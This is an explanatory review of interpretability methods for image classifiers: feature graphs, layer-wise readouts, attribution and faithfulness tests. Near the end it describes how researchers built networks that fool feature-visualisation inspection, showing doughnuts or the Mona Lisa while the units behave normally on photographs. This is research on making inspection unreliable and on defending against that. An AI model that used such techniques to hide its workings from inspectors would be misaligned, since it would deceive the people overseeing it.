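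The other transcoder study of vision transformers, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026), used the same architecture on two CLIP models to measure how much each layer contributes to later ones, but it draws no graph of features. Each layer's MLP output came mostly from features in that same layer for patch tokens, but from many earlier layers for the class token.

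They also replaced the MLPs with the transcoder's estimates and measured accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. With one of the CLIP models and one type of transcoder, accuracy was 80.4% before any replacement, 80.9% when they replaced all the MLP outputs for the class token alone, and 68.9% when they replaced them for every token. Accuracy barely fell when they limited the replacement to the last five layers, so errors in the earlier patch computations caused most of the drop.

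Chen and colleagues trained their transcoders with other settings, so these figures don't apply directly to their work. The figures still suggest more caution about "blue" and "grid" than about "school bus", because colour and texture features come from the part of the network that was hardest to replace. Chen and colleagues describe no error node to show viewers how much is missing at each step.

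### What came from language models

Both kinds of graph adapt work on language models. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced a method called circuit tracing, which Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, restate and extend. A researcher replaces each MLP with transcoder features and adds error nodes for what these get wrong. For a given prompt, the researcher then freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they had. With these and the other non-linear steps fixed, the rest of the model is a chain of weighted sums, so the attributions that arrive at a feature add up exactly to its input:

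attribution (s → t) = activation of s × weight (s → t) in the frozen model

input of t = Σ over s of attribution (s → t)

The residual replacement model keeps the feature-based surrogate and error nodes used in language-model graphs, and Chen and colleagues keep the cross-layer transcoder. The main change for images is that both methods merge corresponding nodes across all patches. A language model's graph has separate nodes for "Texas" at different words, which is manageable for a short prompt.

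Yang and colleagues applied circuit tracing to Gemma 3, a model that answers questions about images. They put their transcoders in the part that processes language, which comes after a separate image encoder that turns 4,096 patches into 256 tokens. Their graphs can show what the model does with a wheel once the encoder has recognised it, but not how the encoder recognised it.

### Grouping and naming nodes automatically

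In these language-model graphs, people still decided which features belonged together and what to call them. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated both steps. It describes each feature by two lists of numbers: how much each word of the prompt contributed to the feature's activation, and how much the feature contributed to each likely answer. It groups features together if both lists are similar.

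The method measures the similarity of each pair of lists, sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity ÷ (input similarity + output similarity)

Two features with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 get a combined score of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. Features that push the answer in opposite directions get zero, which keeps a feature that supports an answer apart from one that reacts to the same words but suppresses that answer. The scores are averaged over the prompts in which both features appear, and a clustering algorithm then sorts the features into however many groups the researcher chooses.

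A language model then uses each group's two lists to write several descriptions of the group. Another model receives only a description and the prompts, and predicts the numbers in the lists. ADAG keeps the description that leads to the best predictions.

One test asked for facts such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. ADAG found a group it labelled "Dallas Texas". Consistent with the label, switching off this group lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. On groups that people had formed by hand, ADAG's descriptions of inputs scored about as well as an expert's, and its descriptions of outputs scored higher. The comparison somewhat favours ADAG, because it could pick the best of 20 attempts using the same score that decided the result.

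Arora and colleagues tested ADAG on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, but not on image classifiers. The grouping could probably carry over, with patches in place of words and class logits in place of answers. It would be useful for the "Granny Smith" graph, where it might merge the repeated features for green into one node. Naming would be harder, since a model would have to work out what the highlighted patches share. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes automatic labelling as much more difficult for images than for text, and some of the features in that paper had no short description.

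### What merging positions and skipping attention leaves out

Merging the positions makes these graphs readable but removes the arrangement of the parts, such as windows above wheels. A viewer can recover some of this from a map of where each feature responded, which Chen and colleagues overlay on the photograph. The map doesn't locate the links between features, so with two buses in the picture, it would mark the wheels of both without showing which wheels contributed to the "school bus" feature at which patch. Merging positions can also cause positive and negative effects at different patches to cancel, as happens when a channel's attributions are summed.

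Merging tokens affects the class token most. In many vision transformers the class scores come from this token alone, yet the residual replacement model averages it with all the patches. Such a graph would hide the contrast that Chatzoudis and colleagues measured, in which patches rely on their own layer and the class token relies on many. Viewers may most want to see the step where the class token collects "round fruit" from the patches, but the residual replacement paper leaves the class token's interactions for later work.

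Leaving out attention hides how information moves between patches. The slopes in both methods include effects that travel through attention, so links between patches still appear. But a line from "wheel" to "school bus" looks the same whether the MLP built the bus feature from what was already in a patch or an attention head brought the wheel information in from another patch. The graph also doesn't show why the head attended to that patch. Suppose the network mistakes a delivery van for a school bus because a head brought in the colour yellow from a sign behind it. The graph would show "yellow" feeding "school bus", which would suggest that the van's paint caused the mistake.

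## How can evidence for a class be followed from layer to layer?

The path from "green" to "Granny Smith" in a feature graph doesn't show at which layer "Granny Smith" overtook the other classes, or how much each layer contributed, though viewers may take the graph for a record of evidence building up layer by layer. "The evidence at layer 6" could mean how well someone can read the class from the activations there, how much the layer adds to the logit, or how much the logit would fall without one of the layer's features. These measures can differ widely for the same photograph. For example, a layer may add nothing directly to the "Granny Smith" logit but still contain the "round" feature that a later layer needs to recognise the apple.

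### What the activations already reveal

To find out what a layer reveals, a researcher can train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that receives only that layer's activations:

score for a class = Σ (activation × probe weight) + constant

The researcher records the activations for many labelled images and fits the probe weights, leaving the network unchanged. Fitting one probe per layer lets the researcher plot accuracy against depth. Alain and Bengio (2017), in *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes*, did this for two convolutional networks, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate linearly with depth. An earlier version of the paper (2016) describes this as an indirect result of training, which requires only the last layer to separate the classes linearly.

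A probe can also pick up information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose most photographs of huskies contain snow, and one layer registers the snow but no later layer uses it. The probe could still recognise huskies by the snow, so its accuracy wouldn't show how the network recognises them.

In a vision transformer, researchers can read out the evidence for a class at any layer without training anything. A token's state has the same length in every layer, so they can apply the class weights from the end of the network to earlier states. This technique comes from language models, where it is called the logit lens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction if no later layer added anything.

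Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the class weights to every token of seven vision transformers, patches included. They then scored how high the correct class ranked:

identifiability = 1 − (number of classes with a higher score ÷ number of classes)

If four of 1,000 classes score higher than the correct one, the identifiability is 0.996. It is 1 if the correct class comes first.

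Most of these networks learn to classify from the class token alone, so nothing in their training asks the patches to match the class weights. Even so, the correct class came first for 61% of patches in the last layer of ViT-B/32, a 12-layer model with 32-pixel patches, and for 73% in a model with 24 layers. Average identifiability rose with depth in all seven models. In ViT-B/32, 96% of images had at least one patch that ranked the correct class first, although the model classified only 82% of images correctly. Some misclassified photographs therefore contained patches that pointed to the right answer. (With dozens of patches per image, though, one correct patch is a much easier target than one correct classification.)

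The patches depend on each other to identify the correct class. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patches, the share of patches that ranked the correct class first fell from 61% to 0.1%. Blocking attention between the patches and the class token made no difference.

Colouring each patch of a photograph by its readout at each layer shows where the class appears, but the display can mark a zebra's surroundings as "zebra" even when the zebra is missing. Patches that showed the object reached the correct class earlier than background patches, but by the deeper layers both kinds ranked it highly. When all the tokens that showed the object were removed, 39% of the remaining background patches still ranked the correct class first, compared with 56% before.

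### How far to trust a readout

Vilas and colleagues also trained probes for every layer and token position of ViT-B/32, using ten examples per class. In some inner layers, the probes identified the class more accurately than the class weights did. But when the team removed patches in order of probe score, the scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the classification.

Their own method did predict this, but it did not measure quite the same thing as the probes. They ranked patches by how much the class token's readout would have improved if the token had attended to them more, which takes account of how information reaches the class token. The probe scores measured only what each patch contained. The experiment is good evidence that a patch can reveal the class without affecting the output, but weaker evidence that class weights are a better readout than probes.

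Early readouts need care because the class weights were trained on final states, and earlier states may represent the same information differently. A low score in layer 2 could mean that the network has not yet identified the class, or that the readout cannot detect it there. According to *What do your logits know?*, a variant called the tuned lens first applies a learned transformation to each layer's state, which gives better-calibrated predictions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies language models that count characters, also describes normalising each state before reading it.

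The layer at which something becomes readable also varies within one picture. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applied the technique to a model that answers questions about images. Patches showing a plate gave no useful readout until the middle layers, where "plate", "white" and "round" appeared. In contrast, "hat" and "bowl" ranked at the top from the earliest layers. An average over many photographs would hide such differences.

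In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) read out only the class token at each layer. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on blurred or noisy photographs, and training on the strongest blur raised its accuracy on new blurred images from 65% to 75%. In the early layers, all versions of the model gave the correct class about the same probability. In the middle to late layers, the versions trained on the strongest distortions gave it a higher probability than the others did. The correct class also became their top prediction at an earlier layer on average, especially for blur.

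That average covers only images for which the correct class ranked first at some layer. If fine-tuning added difficult images to this group, the two models' averages are taken over different sets of images. The first layer at which a class leads is also an unreliable marker, because the class can lose the lead in a later layer.

### What each layer adds

To explain such reversals, a display has to show what each layer contributed. In a transformer, this is possible because the residual stream is a running sum:

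final state = starting state + Σ over layers (attention output + MLP output)

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this lets a researcher isolate the share of one layer or attention head, a technique called direct logit attribution. For two classes, A and B, the researcher multiplies each output by the difference between their class weights:

change in A's lead over B = (weights of A − weights of B) · layer's output

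The changes, the starting state and any constants add up to the final lead. The sum is exact only if the researcher freezes the normalisation of the final state, as in circuit tracing.

Here is an invented case with three layers, leaving out the starting state and constants:

| Layer | Change in logit A | Change in logit B | Change in A's lead | Running lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
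| 2 | +0.3 | +1.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 3 | +1.5 | −0.6 | +2.1 | 1.6 |

A display of A's logit alone would show it rising in every layer. The running lead shows that B overtook A in layer 2, even though that layer raised both logits. A chart of the final contributions without the running total would show a negative bar for layer 2, but the viewer would have to work out that B had taken the lead.

Vilas and colleagues found parts of real networks that raise several logits together. An MLP updates a token by adding many fixed vectors to it. One such vector, in the eleventh layer of ViT-B/32, most strongly raises the logits for "racket", "tennis ball", "ping-pong ball", "volleyball" and "croquet ball". If the network adds a large amount of this vector, the logit for "tennis ball" can rise sharply while its lead over "ping-pong ball" hardly changes.

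The team also compared attention with MLPs by counting how often a layer's output had a higher logit for the correct class than the state it read. Attention layers did this more often than chance in at least some parts of each network, while the MLPs of most models did so only around the second-last layer. However, the formula as published can miss real increases. If the state has a logit of 5 and the MLP adds 1, the logit rises to 6, but the formula compares 1 with 5 and counts no increase. So the low counts for most MLPs don't mean that they lowered the correct class's logit.

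A layer's direct contribution also leaves out its effect through later layers. Suppose layer 1 in the table detects floppy ears, and layer 3 adds its +2.1 only when layer 1 detects them. Layer 1's direct contribution is +0.4, but removing its output would reduce A's lead by 2.5. Both numbers are correct, but a viewer who wants to know what the classification depended on needs the 2.5.

### When features only work together

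Removing one feature at a time has its own difficulties when features combine. Suppose a network has the following activations for a photograph:

wheel = 2, window = 3, grass = 1

car = max(0, wheel + window − 4) = 1

logit = 3 × car + 0.5 × grass = 3.5

Because of the constant −4, neither the wheel nor the window can activate the car unit alone. Without the wheel, the sum is −1, so the car unit falls to zero and the logit drops by 3. Removing the window also lowers the logit by 3. Removing both still lowers it by only 3, because the car unit can't fall below zero.

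Activation times slope, the rule behind many feature graphs, gives different numbers. While the car unit is active, increasing the wheel or the window by 1 raises the logit by 3, so each has a slope of 3:

| Item | Activation | Drop in logit when removed | Activation × slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Window | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Grass | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Constant (−4) | | | −12 |
| Total | | 6.5 | 3.5 |

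The three features add up to 15.5, far more than the logit. The remaining −12 is the constant multiplied by the car unit's weight of 3. Most graphs have no node for constants, so they don't show this part. The effects of removing each feature separately don't add up to the logit either, because the same 3 is included in both the wheel's effect and the window's.

If edge thickness represents activation times slope, the window's edge is 50% thicker than the wheel's, although the car unit depends on both equally. The edges can also be thick when the car unit adds little to the logit. If the window activation were 2.1, the car unit's activation would be 0.1 and it would add only 0.3 to the logit. The edges would still have values of 6 and 6.3, but the constant would cancel nearly all of their sum. If the window activation fell to 1.9, the car unit would switch off and both edges would disappear.

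Such an edge therefore shows how sensitive the logit is to the feature at the current activations, multiplied by the feature's own activation. This may differ from how much the logit would fall if the feature were removed.

### A model built to add up

One response is to change the network so that no constants are left over. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, started from B-cos networks, which have no constants and replace the usual cut-off at zero with a different rule:

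output = (w · x) × |cosine of the angle between w and x|^(B−1)

Here x is the input and w is a list of weights scaled to length 1. The cosine is 1 when the input has the same pattern as the weights, and it falls as they differ more. For any one image, each layer multiplies its input by a set of numbers, so the whole network does too. These numbers change from image to image, but for each image they split the output into contributions from the inputs that add up to it exactly.

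The team then inserted a sparse autoencoder, also without constants, into one of the layers. In FaCT, the later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction. Whatever it fails to capture is unavailable to the classifier as well, so the graph needs no error node:

logit = Σ over concepts (contribution of the concept)

FaCT's concepts are the features its autoencoder learns, and all classes share them. The same calculation divides a concept's activation among the pixels or among the concepts of an earlier layer. In one example, an early "yellow" concept supplies 4.3% of the logit for "school bus", and an early "curve" concept supplies 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept. The concepts in the early layer together account for the whole logit, and so do those in the late layer, so a viewer should not add the contribution of "yellow" in one layer to that of "wheel" in another.

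On ImageNet, FaCT's reconstruction lowered accuracy by less than 3% compared with the same B-cos networks without autoencoders, across versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer. Earlier layers needed more active concepts to reach the same accuracy. Processing each image took less than 0.2 milliseconds longer. For many users, the larger drawback is having to adopt a different model, because a FaCT trace cannot explain a classification made by an ordinary GoogLeNet.

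### What adding up does not settle

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call their traces faithful because the contributions add up to the logit that the model actually computed. But a concept's contribution can differ from how much the output would fall without that concept. For example, a B-cos unit with B = 2, equal weights for wheel and window, and the same activations of 2 and 3 as before has an output of 3.5, with 1.4 attributed to the wheel and 2.1 to the window. Removing the wheel, however, lowers the output by 2.0, and removing the window lowers it by 2.5. In both cases the cosine also falls, because the remaining input matches the weights less well. The contributions include this joint effect of wheel and window but don't show it separately.

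The team also found a few concepts in early layers that were active for every image, and deleting them made accuracy collapse. They suspect that these concepts represent average activations, which the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. If so, the concepts play much the same role as constants in an ordinary network. A display should mark them as always active, or viewers may look for a visual meaning in them where there is none.

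FaCT's shared concepts are most useful for comparing classes. When a version of DenseNet-121 labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", FaCT traced the logits for both sports. Concepts for a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and limbs contributed to both classes, and two other concepts each contributed to only one. For the same photograph, CRAFT's class-specific concepts included what looked like the same floor for each sport, but CRAFT did not link the two floor concepts.

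The display gives each contribution as a percentage of the class's total positive contributions. This shows what the classes have in common, but not exactly why volleyball won. Suppose the positive contributions total 20 for volleyball and 15 for basketball, and the ball supplies 10% of each. The ball then adds 2 to volleyball's logit and 1.5 to basketball's, which increases volleyball's lead by 0.5. The display also omits negative contributions, which could have decided the result.

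### Following a chosen concept through the layers

While FaCT finds its own concepts, *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose one, such as "striped", and measures its contribution at several layers of an existing convolutional network. The user supplies example images, typically 30 to 200. The method subtracts the average activations for random images from those for the examples and averages the result over positions, which gives each channel a weight for "striped". Applying these weights to a new photograph produces a map of where the network detected stripes.

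To measure the effect on a class, the method uses integrated gradients. This technique scales all of a layer's activations up from zero to their actual values and averages the slope along the way:

attribution = activation × average slope

In the wheel-and-window example, the car unit switches on once the activations reach 80% of their final values, so the slope is 3 for only the last fifth of the path and averages 0.6 over the whole path. The wheel receives 1.2, the window 1.8 and the grass 0.5, which add up to 3.5 with no constant left over. As with FaCT, these numbers are shares of the output, not how much the output would fall if each feature were removed.

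Visual-TCAV then discards negative attributions, rescales the positive ones and adds up those that match the concept's channels and location. After rescaling, the positive attributions total 1 for the class whose logit rose most from the zero baseline. In one photograph, a ResNet mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" logit.

De Santis and colleagues calculated attributions for the last seven layers of three ImageNet networks, averaged over 200 images per class. Most attributions rose substantially towards the output, such as that of "striped" for "zebra", but "dimples" and "spherical" had higher attributions for "golf ball" in some earlier layers. In a network that classified celebrities by gender, "lipstick" and "beard" already distinguished the classes in earlier layers.

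Each layer's attribution is a new estimate of the concept's share in the same final logit, so these curves don't show evidence adding up across the seven layers. A higher value in the last layer may also mean that the concept has become harder to separate from the class. If the network's last layer represents stripes mainly as a sign of zebras, the weights for "striped" will cover much of what the network uses to recognise zebras. The user's concepts can also overlap, as "car" and "wheel" do, so the team warns against adding their attributions.

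### Evidence from what is missing

The same team tested the method on small networks trained to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They added a letter to some or all of the training images: C for cucumber, T for taxi and Z for zebra. They then gave test images the wrong letters, to see whether each network relied on the letter or the object. The attributions mostly matched the results. For instance, as the networks came to rely more on the letters, accuracy on cucumbers fell and so did the attribution to the cucumber itself.

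The network trained with letters on every image had learned to label any image without a C or a T "zebra", whether or not a Z was present. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z an attribution close to zero, but it could not show that the label depended on the absence of the other letters.

Keeping the negative attributions would not have been enough. If a C lowers the "zebra" logit but the photograph contains no C, the C detector has an activation of zero, and zero times any slope is zero. A display can show the absence as evidence only if it compares the activation with a reference value. Suppose the C detector has an average activation of 1 over all images and a slope of −2 for "zebra":

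attribution of the missing C = (0 − 1) × (−2) = +2

The residual replacement model's graphs subtract a similar reference, the median. That would not help show the absence of C here, because two thirds of the images have no C and the median is probably zero. The choice of reference therefore determines which absences a viewer can see.

### What a stepwise display should show

A display that follows a classification through the layers should start with the competing classes. For a transformer, it could plot the winning class's running lead over its strongest rival, with a bar for each layer's positive or negative contribution. The strongest rival may change between layers, so viewers need to be able to switch rivals. Probe results should appear in a separate row, since a probe can detect a class at a layer that does nothing to favour it.

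Next to each layer, the display could list the features that changed the lead most in either direction. Features that favoured the rival should be as prominent as those that favoured the winner. Missing features need a distinct symbol and a note of the reference value, such as "no C, compared with the average image".

Joint effects are harder to show, because a graph of 100 features has 4,950 pairs. A practical compromise is to test only pairs that feed the same later unit, by removing each feature alone and then both together. Removing the wheel, the window or both causes the same loss of 3, so the display could draw a bracket around the two features and label it "needs both: 3". If instead either of two wheel detectors is enough to activate the car unit, removing one causes no loss, but removing both causes a loss of 3. Edges based on single removals would then have no thickness, while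 a bracket labelled "needs either: 3" would show that the classification depends on the wheels.

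## Does the picture match what the network does?

A feature graph implies three separate claims. The nodes of the "Granny Smith" graph suggest that the vision transformer relied on features for green, for round fruit and for this kind of apple, and on little else. Each edge suggests that one feature helped to activate another. The pictures suggest that the features respond to greenness or roundness. Each claim needs its own test, because any of them can be false while the others are true. For example, a graph can connect the right features in the wrong way, or connect them correctly but show a misleading picture for one of them.

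### Do the nodes account for the output?

To test the nodes, researchers run the network with only the graph's units active. They choose a number m that summarises the output, such as the logit of the class, and measure it for the full network G, for the graph C alone, and with every unit ablated (∅):

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(G) − m(∅))

Suppose the class score is 10 in the full network, 2 when every feature is set to its typical value, and 8 when only the graph's features keep their real activations. Faithfulness is then (8 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 75%.

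This shows that the graph's features are nearly enough to produce the score, but not that the network needs them. A graph with one of two interchangeable wheel detectors can be highly faithful, although the network would recognise the car without that detector. To check for this, researchers ablate the graph's units and keep all the others (G∖C):

completeness = (m(G∖C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(G) − m(∅))

Confusingly, lower completeness is better, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports 1 − completeness. If the score falls from 10 to 3 when the graph's features are removed, completeness is 12.5% and the reported figure is 87.5%. Units can also be necessary without being sufficient. For example, the wheel unit can't activate the car unit without a window.

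Both scores depend on what replaces the missing activations. The residual replacement paper uses each feature's median, Chen and colleagues use its mean, and Kwon and colleagues use zero, so their results are not directly comparable. A faithful graph may also explain less than its score suggests, because it can include error nodes, which can help reproduce an output even though nobody knows what they represent. One of the residual replacement graphs, for a feature that responds to the left side of objects, includes such a node.

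### Do the edges carry an effect?

Neither formula tests the edges, so the same paper adds a measure called causality. The team ablates the graph's features in one layer and measures how much its features in a later layer fall:

causality = average over the later features of (fall in activation ÷ original activation)

If one later feature falls from 4 to 1, another falls from 2 to 1 and a third stays at 5, they lose 75%, 50% and 0%, and causality is the average of these losses, about 42%. The team then averages causality over all the layers.

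The test ablates all of a layer's selected features together, so it can't check individual edges. Connecting the same features differently in the "Granny Smith" graph would leave its causality unchanged.

### Scores for the residual replacement model

The team ran all three tests on 1,500 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set. These are the results for the supervised transformer:

| How the graph's features were chosen | Faithfulness | 1 − completeness | Causality |
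|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.2% | 78.1% | 35.6% |
| By total importance | 64.9% | 94.2% | 46.9% |
| By importance through features already selected | 74.2% | 93.4% | 48.6% |
| The same, with corrected slopes | 94.1% | 99.6% | 54.5% |

Most of the gain in faithfulness came from correcting the slopes. The final method reached 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. With neurons as nodes instead of learned features, it reached only 61.4% for the supervised transformer and 32.4% for CLIP. Random neurons scored 25.0% for CLIP. The lower scores with neurons are good evidence for using sparse autoencoders in these graphs.

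The completeness results are less informative because random features already score 78.1% (90.1% for DINOv2). Causality scores are well above the random level, but the later features kept almost half of their activation on average. The graphs therefore show which features matter to the class better than they show what activates those features.

A comparison with the method of Rajaram and colleagues shows that the two can come apart. The residual replacement team reimplemented that method, which selects units by their influence on neighbouring layers and not on the class. It had slightly higher causality, 57.2%, but a faithfulness of only 56.3%. (The original team had not released its code, so a better implementation might score higher.)

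The 94.1% is the area under a curve covering eleven graph sizes, from no features to all of them, so it is not a score for the "Granny Smith" drawing, which has three features per layer. The smallest size above zero is 0.1% of the largest layer's features, or three in a layer of 3,000, but the paper gives no separate score for it. If graph size runs along a linear axis, small graphs hardly affect the total. A method whose graphs reproduced nothing with up to 5% of the features and everything from 10% upwards would still score 92.5%. In a layer of 3,000, 5% is 150 features, far too many to read. The real small graphs are probably much better than that, but to judge the drawing, a reader needs a faithfulness score for a graph of that size.

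The team also counts any faithfulness above 100% as 100%. Small graphs mostly leave out features that lowered the class score, so the score could rise from 10 to 13 and the graph would still count as 100% faithful. A graph could therefore get full marks for faithfulness while showing none of the evidence against the class.

### Tests of the other graphs

Chen and colleagues tested the transcoder graphs that cover a whole class. They picked the ten earlier features with the highest adjusted weights, set them to their mean activation, and measured accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes:

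| Features set to their mean | CLIP | DINO | Supervised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Ten chosen by joint activity | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Ten chosen by unadjusted weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ten chosen by adjusted weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Random features are an easy baseline to beat, since most are probably inactive for any given class. The adjusted weights also clearly beat features chosen by joint activity, which are a harder baseline. Their advantage over unadjusted weights is less certain for DINO, where the gap of 0.05 is smaller than the change that random ablation caused in CLIP.

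Chen and colleagues conclude that the weights capture genuine relations between concepts. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the weights help find features the classifier needs. It didn't measure whether ablating an earlier feature weakened the later feature the graph connects it to. The team acknowledges that these graphs do not fully capture causal relations.

They also measured the faithfulness of their graphs for individual predictions and plotted it for different graph sizes, which is more useful than one combined score. The transcoder graphs were more faithful than graphs made with sparse autoencoders at every size, by an average of 24.4% for CLIP. However, the team combined the graphs of all the images in a class before testing, so the result doesn't show how faithful the "School Bus" graph is to its one photograph.

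Kwon and colleagues tested Granular Concept Circuits by setting the units in the circuits to zero for 100 ImageNet photographs. In ResNet-50, the average logit fell from 17.2 to 6.4. It fell only to 16.1 when they zeroed as many units outside the circuits, and to 15.7 when they zeroed units at random. They describe the circuits as faithful and complete, but they never ran a circuit on its own, so the experiment shows that the circuits are necessary, not that they are sufficient.

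It also gives little evidence about which links belong in a circuit. When the team loosened the cutoff for links, the circuits grew, but removing them didn't lower the logit any further. A separate experiment tested the links themselves in the last block of ResNet-50. Deleting links from strongest to weakest steadily reduced performance, and adding them back restored it. Rajaram and colleagues' method did slightly better in this experiment. Of these tests, this one comes closest to checking the edges a viewer sees, but it covers only one block.

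Kowal and colleagues tested the nodes of the Visual Concept Connectome by subtracting a concept's direction from the activations in each of four layers:

new activations = activations − ε × concept direction

Here ε sets the strength of the change. Over 50 classes, subtracting the concept directions reduced accuracy faster than subtracting random ones. But each concept direction is the average activation of a cluster of image segments, so it probably includes activity common to all images, and subtracting it might damage the recognition of any class. Subtracting concepts that belong to other classes would be a fairer comparison.

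The test of the edges compares two numbers for each concept and class. The first is the average edge weight along each path from the concept to the class, averaged over all the paths. The second is the sum of the class logits for the concept's segments, each shown to the network on a blank background. The two numbers were positively correlated in all the networks tested. However, the sum can be higher simply because a concept has more segments. Averaging also hides weak links, since a path with weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same average as one with 0.7 throughout. The correlation supports using the edge weights as a rough guide to which concepts matter for a class, but it doesn't validate any particular edge.

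### What happens when someone removes a shortcut?

People can also test a graph by using it to find and correct a network's reliance on a misleading cue. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often contain graffiti. In the residual replacement graph for one such photograph, a "freight car" feature in a late layer draws on features for graffiti, a container and wheels.

The team made three-feature graphs for seven classes that earlier research had linked to such shortcuts. In each graph, they picked one suspicious feature by hand, such as graffiti for "freight car", a bird feeder for "hummingbird" or eucalyptus for "koala", and ablated it. They then used AUC to measure how well the network separated photographs of each class from photographs that contained only the shortcut. AUC is the probability that a random photograph of the class gets a higher class score than a random photograph of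 the shortcut. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

The mean AUC over the seven classes rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848. SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917. Coming so close with one photograph per class is impressive and suggests that even the small graphs contain features that matter. But the team already knew which shortcuts to look for. The result also doesn't show that the edges helped, because the team did not compare the graphs with a plain list of the most important features in the same layer, which might have revealed the graffiti just as well.

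Chen and colleagues tried to remove background shortcuts without choosing features by hand. They used Waterbirds, a dataset in which the type of bird usually matches the background, so a classifier can learn to recognise the land or water instead of the bird. They built one graph from training images with water and another from images with land. They assumed that features in both graphs described the birds, and set the features found in only one graph to their mean:

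removed features = (water graph ∪ land graph) − (water graph ∩ land graph)

The classifier was a linear probe on CLIP, and its accuracy changed as follows:

| Intervention | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| SpLiCE, with land-related concepts removed by hand | 0.97 | 0.60 |
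| Transcoder features | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The gain for waterbirds on land is large, and the comparison with random active features makes it unlikely that removing just any features would have worked as well. However, both groups have land backgrounds. If the intervention had simply made the classifier answer "waterbird" more often, accuracy would also have risen for waterbirds on land and fallen slightly for landbirds on land. The results for birds on water would show whether this happened. It is also doubtful that the features found only in the water graph all represent background. If most of the water images show waterbirds, features of those birds may appear only in that graph, and the method will remove them too.

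Even a successful intervention supports only part of a graph. If removing "graffiti" reduces false "freight car" labels, the graffiti feature affected the output and its label is probably right. The edge from "wheel" could still be wrong, or the graph could lack an important feature. The edge from "graffiti" to the "freight car" feature could also be wrong, because graffiti might affect the logit by another route. One way to test this edge is to ablate "graffiti" while holding the "freight car" feature at its original activation. If the effect runs through that feature, the logit should hardly change.

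### Can a feature visualisation show the wrong thing?

The ablations test what a unit does, regardless of the picture used to represent it. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the pictures themselves. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant images, and they built networks in which this happens.

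One example starts with a GoogLeNet unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts. The team trained a small classifier E that gives 1 for natural images and 0 for feature visualisations, including the noise they start from. They then connected the units roughly like this, with k a very large number:

B = max(0, doughnut − k × E)

C = max(0, feather − k × (1 − E))

A = B + C

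For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and the new unit A responds to feathers. When an optimiser is used to activate A, E is 0, so C is 0 and the optimiser can only raise A by producing an image of a doughnut. The team used this design to swap the pictures of all the units in the last layer, which lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also used it to make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa.

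Another attack needs no classifier, because optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The team added hidden units to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero until an activation exceeds the natural range, then push the optimiser towards a picture of the attacker's choice. The optimised images for all 512 units in one layer came out nearly identical, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

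Both attacks require control over the network, so they matter most when an outside inspector has to rely on a model that someone else built. Geirhos and colleagues expect this to be rare. Their more general concern is whether ordinary networks also process optimised images differently from photographs. To find out, they took the feature visualisation of each class in an unmodified GoogLeNet and compared the activations it caused with those caused by photographs of that class. They expressed the similarity on this scale:

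similarity = (visualisation and same class − different classes) ÷ (same class − different classes)

Each term is an average correlation between the activations for two images, so a score of 1 means that the visualisation resembles a photograph of its class as much as another photograph of that class does. A score of 0 means that the visualisation resembles the photograph no more than a photograph of an unrelated class would. The scores were close to 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

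The result weakens the idea that a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network recognises a cat. But the team tested only the class units in the last layer, because their correct meaning is known. Most composites use feature visualisations of hidden channels, such as the floppy-ear detector, and the result could be different for those. The comparison also covers all the activity in each layer, including activity that has no effect on the class, so a visualisation with an unnatural background could score low even if it activates the same important units as a photograph.

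Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a unit's most and least activating images does not guarantee good predictions of its responses to other images. If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, a guess of 5 is never wrong by more than 5. For neural networks in general, no method that uses only the two extreme images and their activations can guarantee a smaller error. For example, two units might both respond most strongly to the same image of a dog's head, but a teddy bear might produce an activation of 8 in one and 1 in the other.

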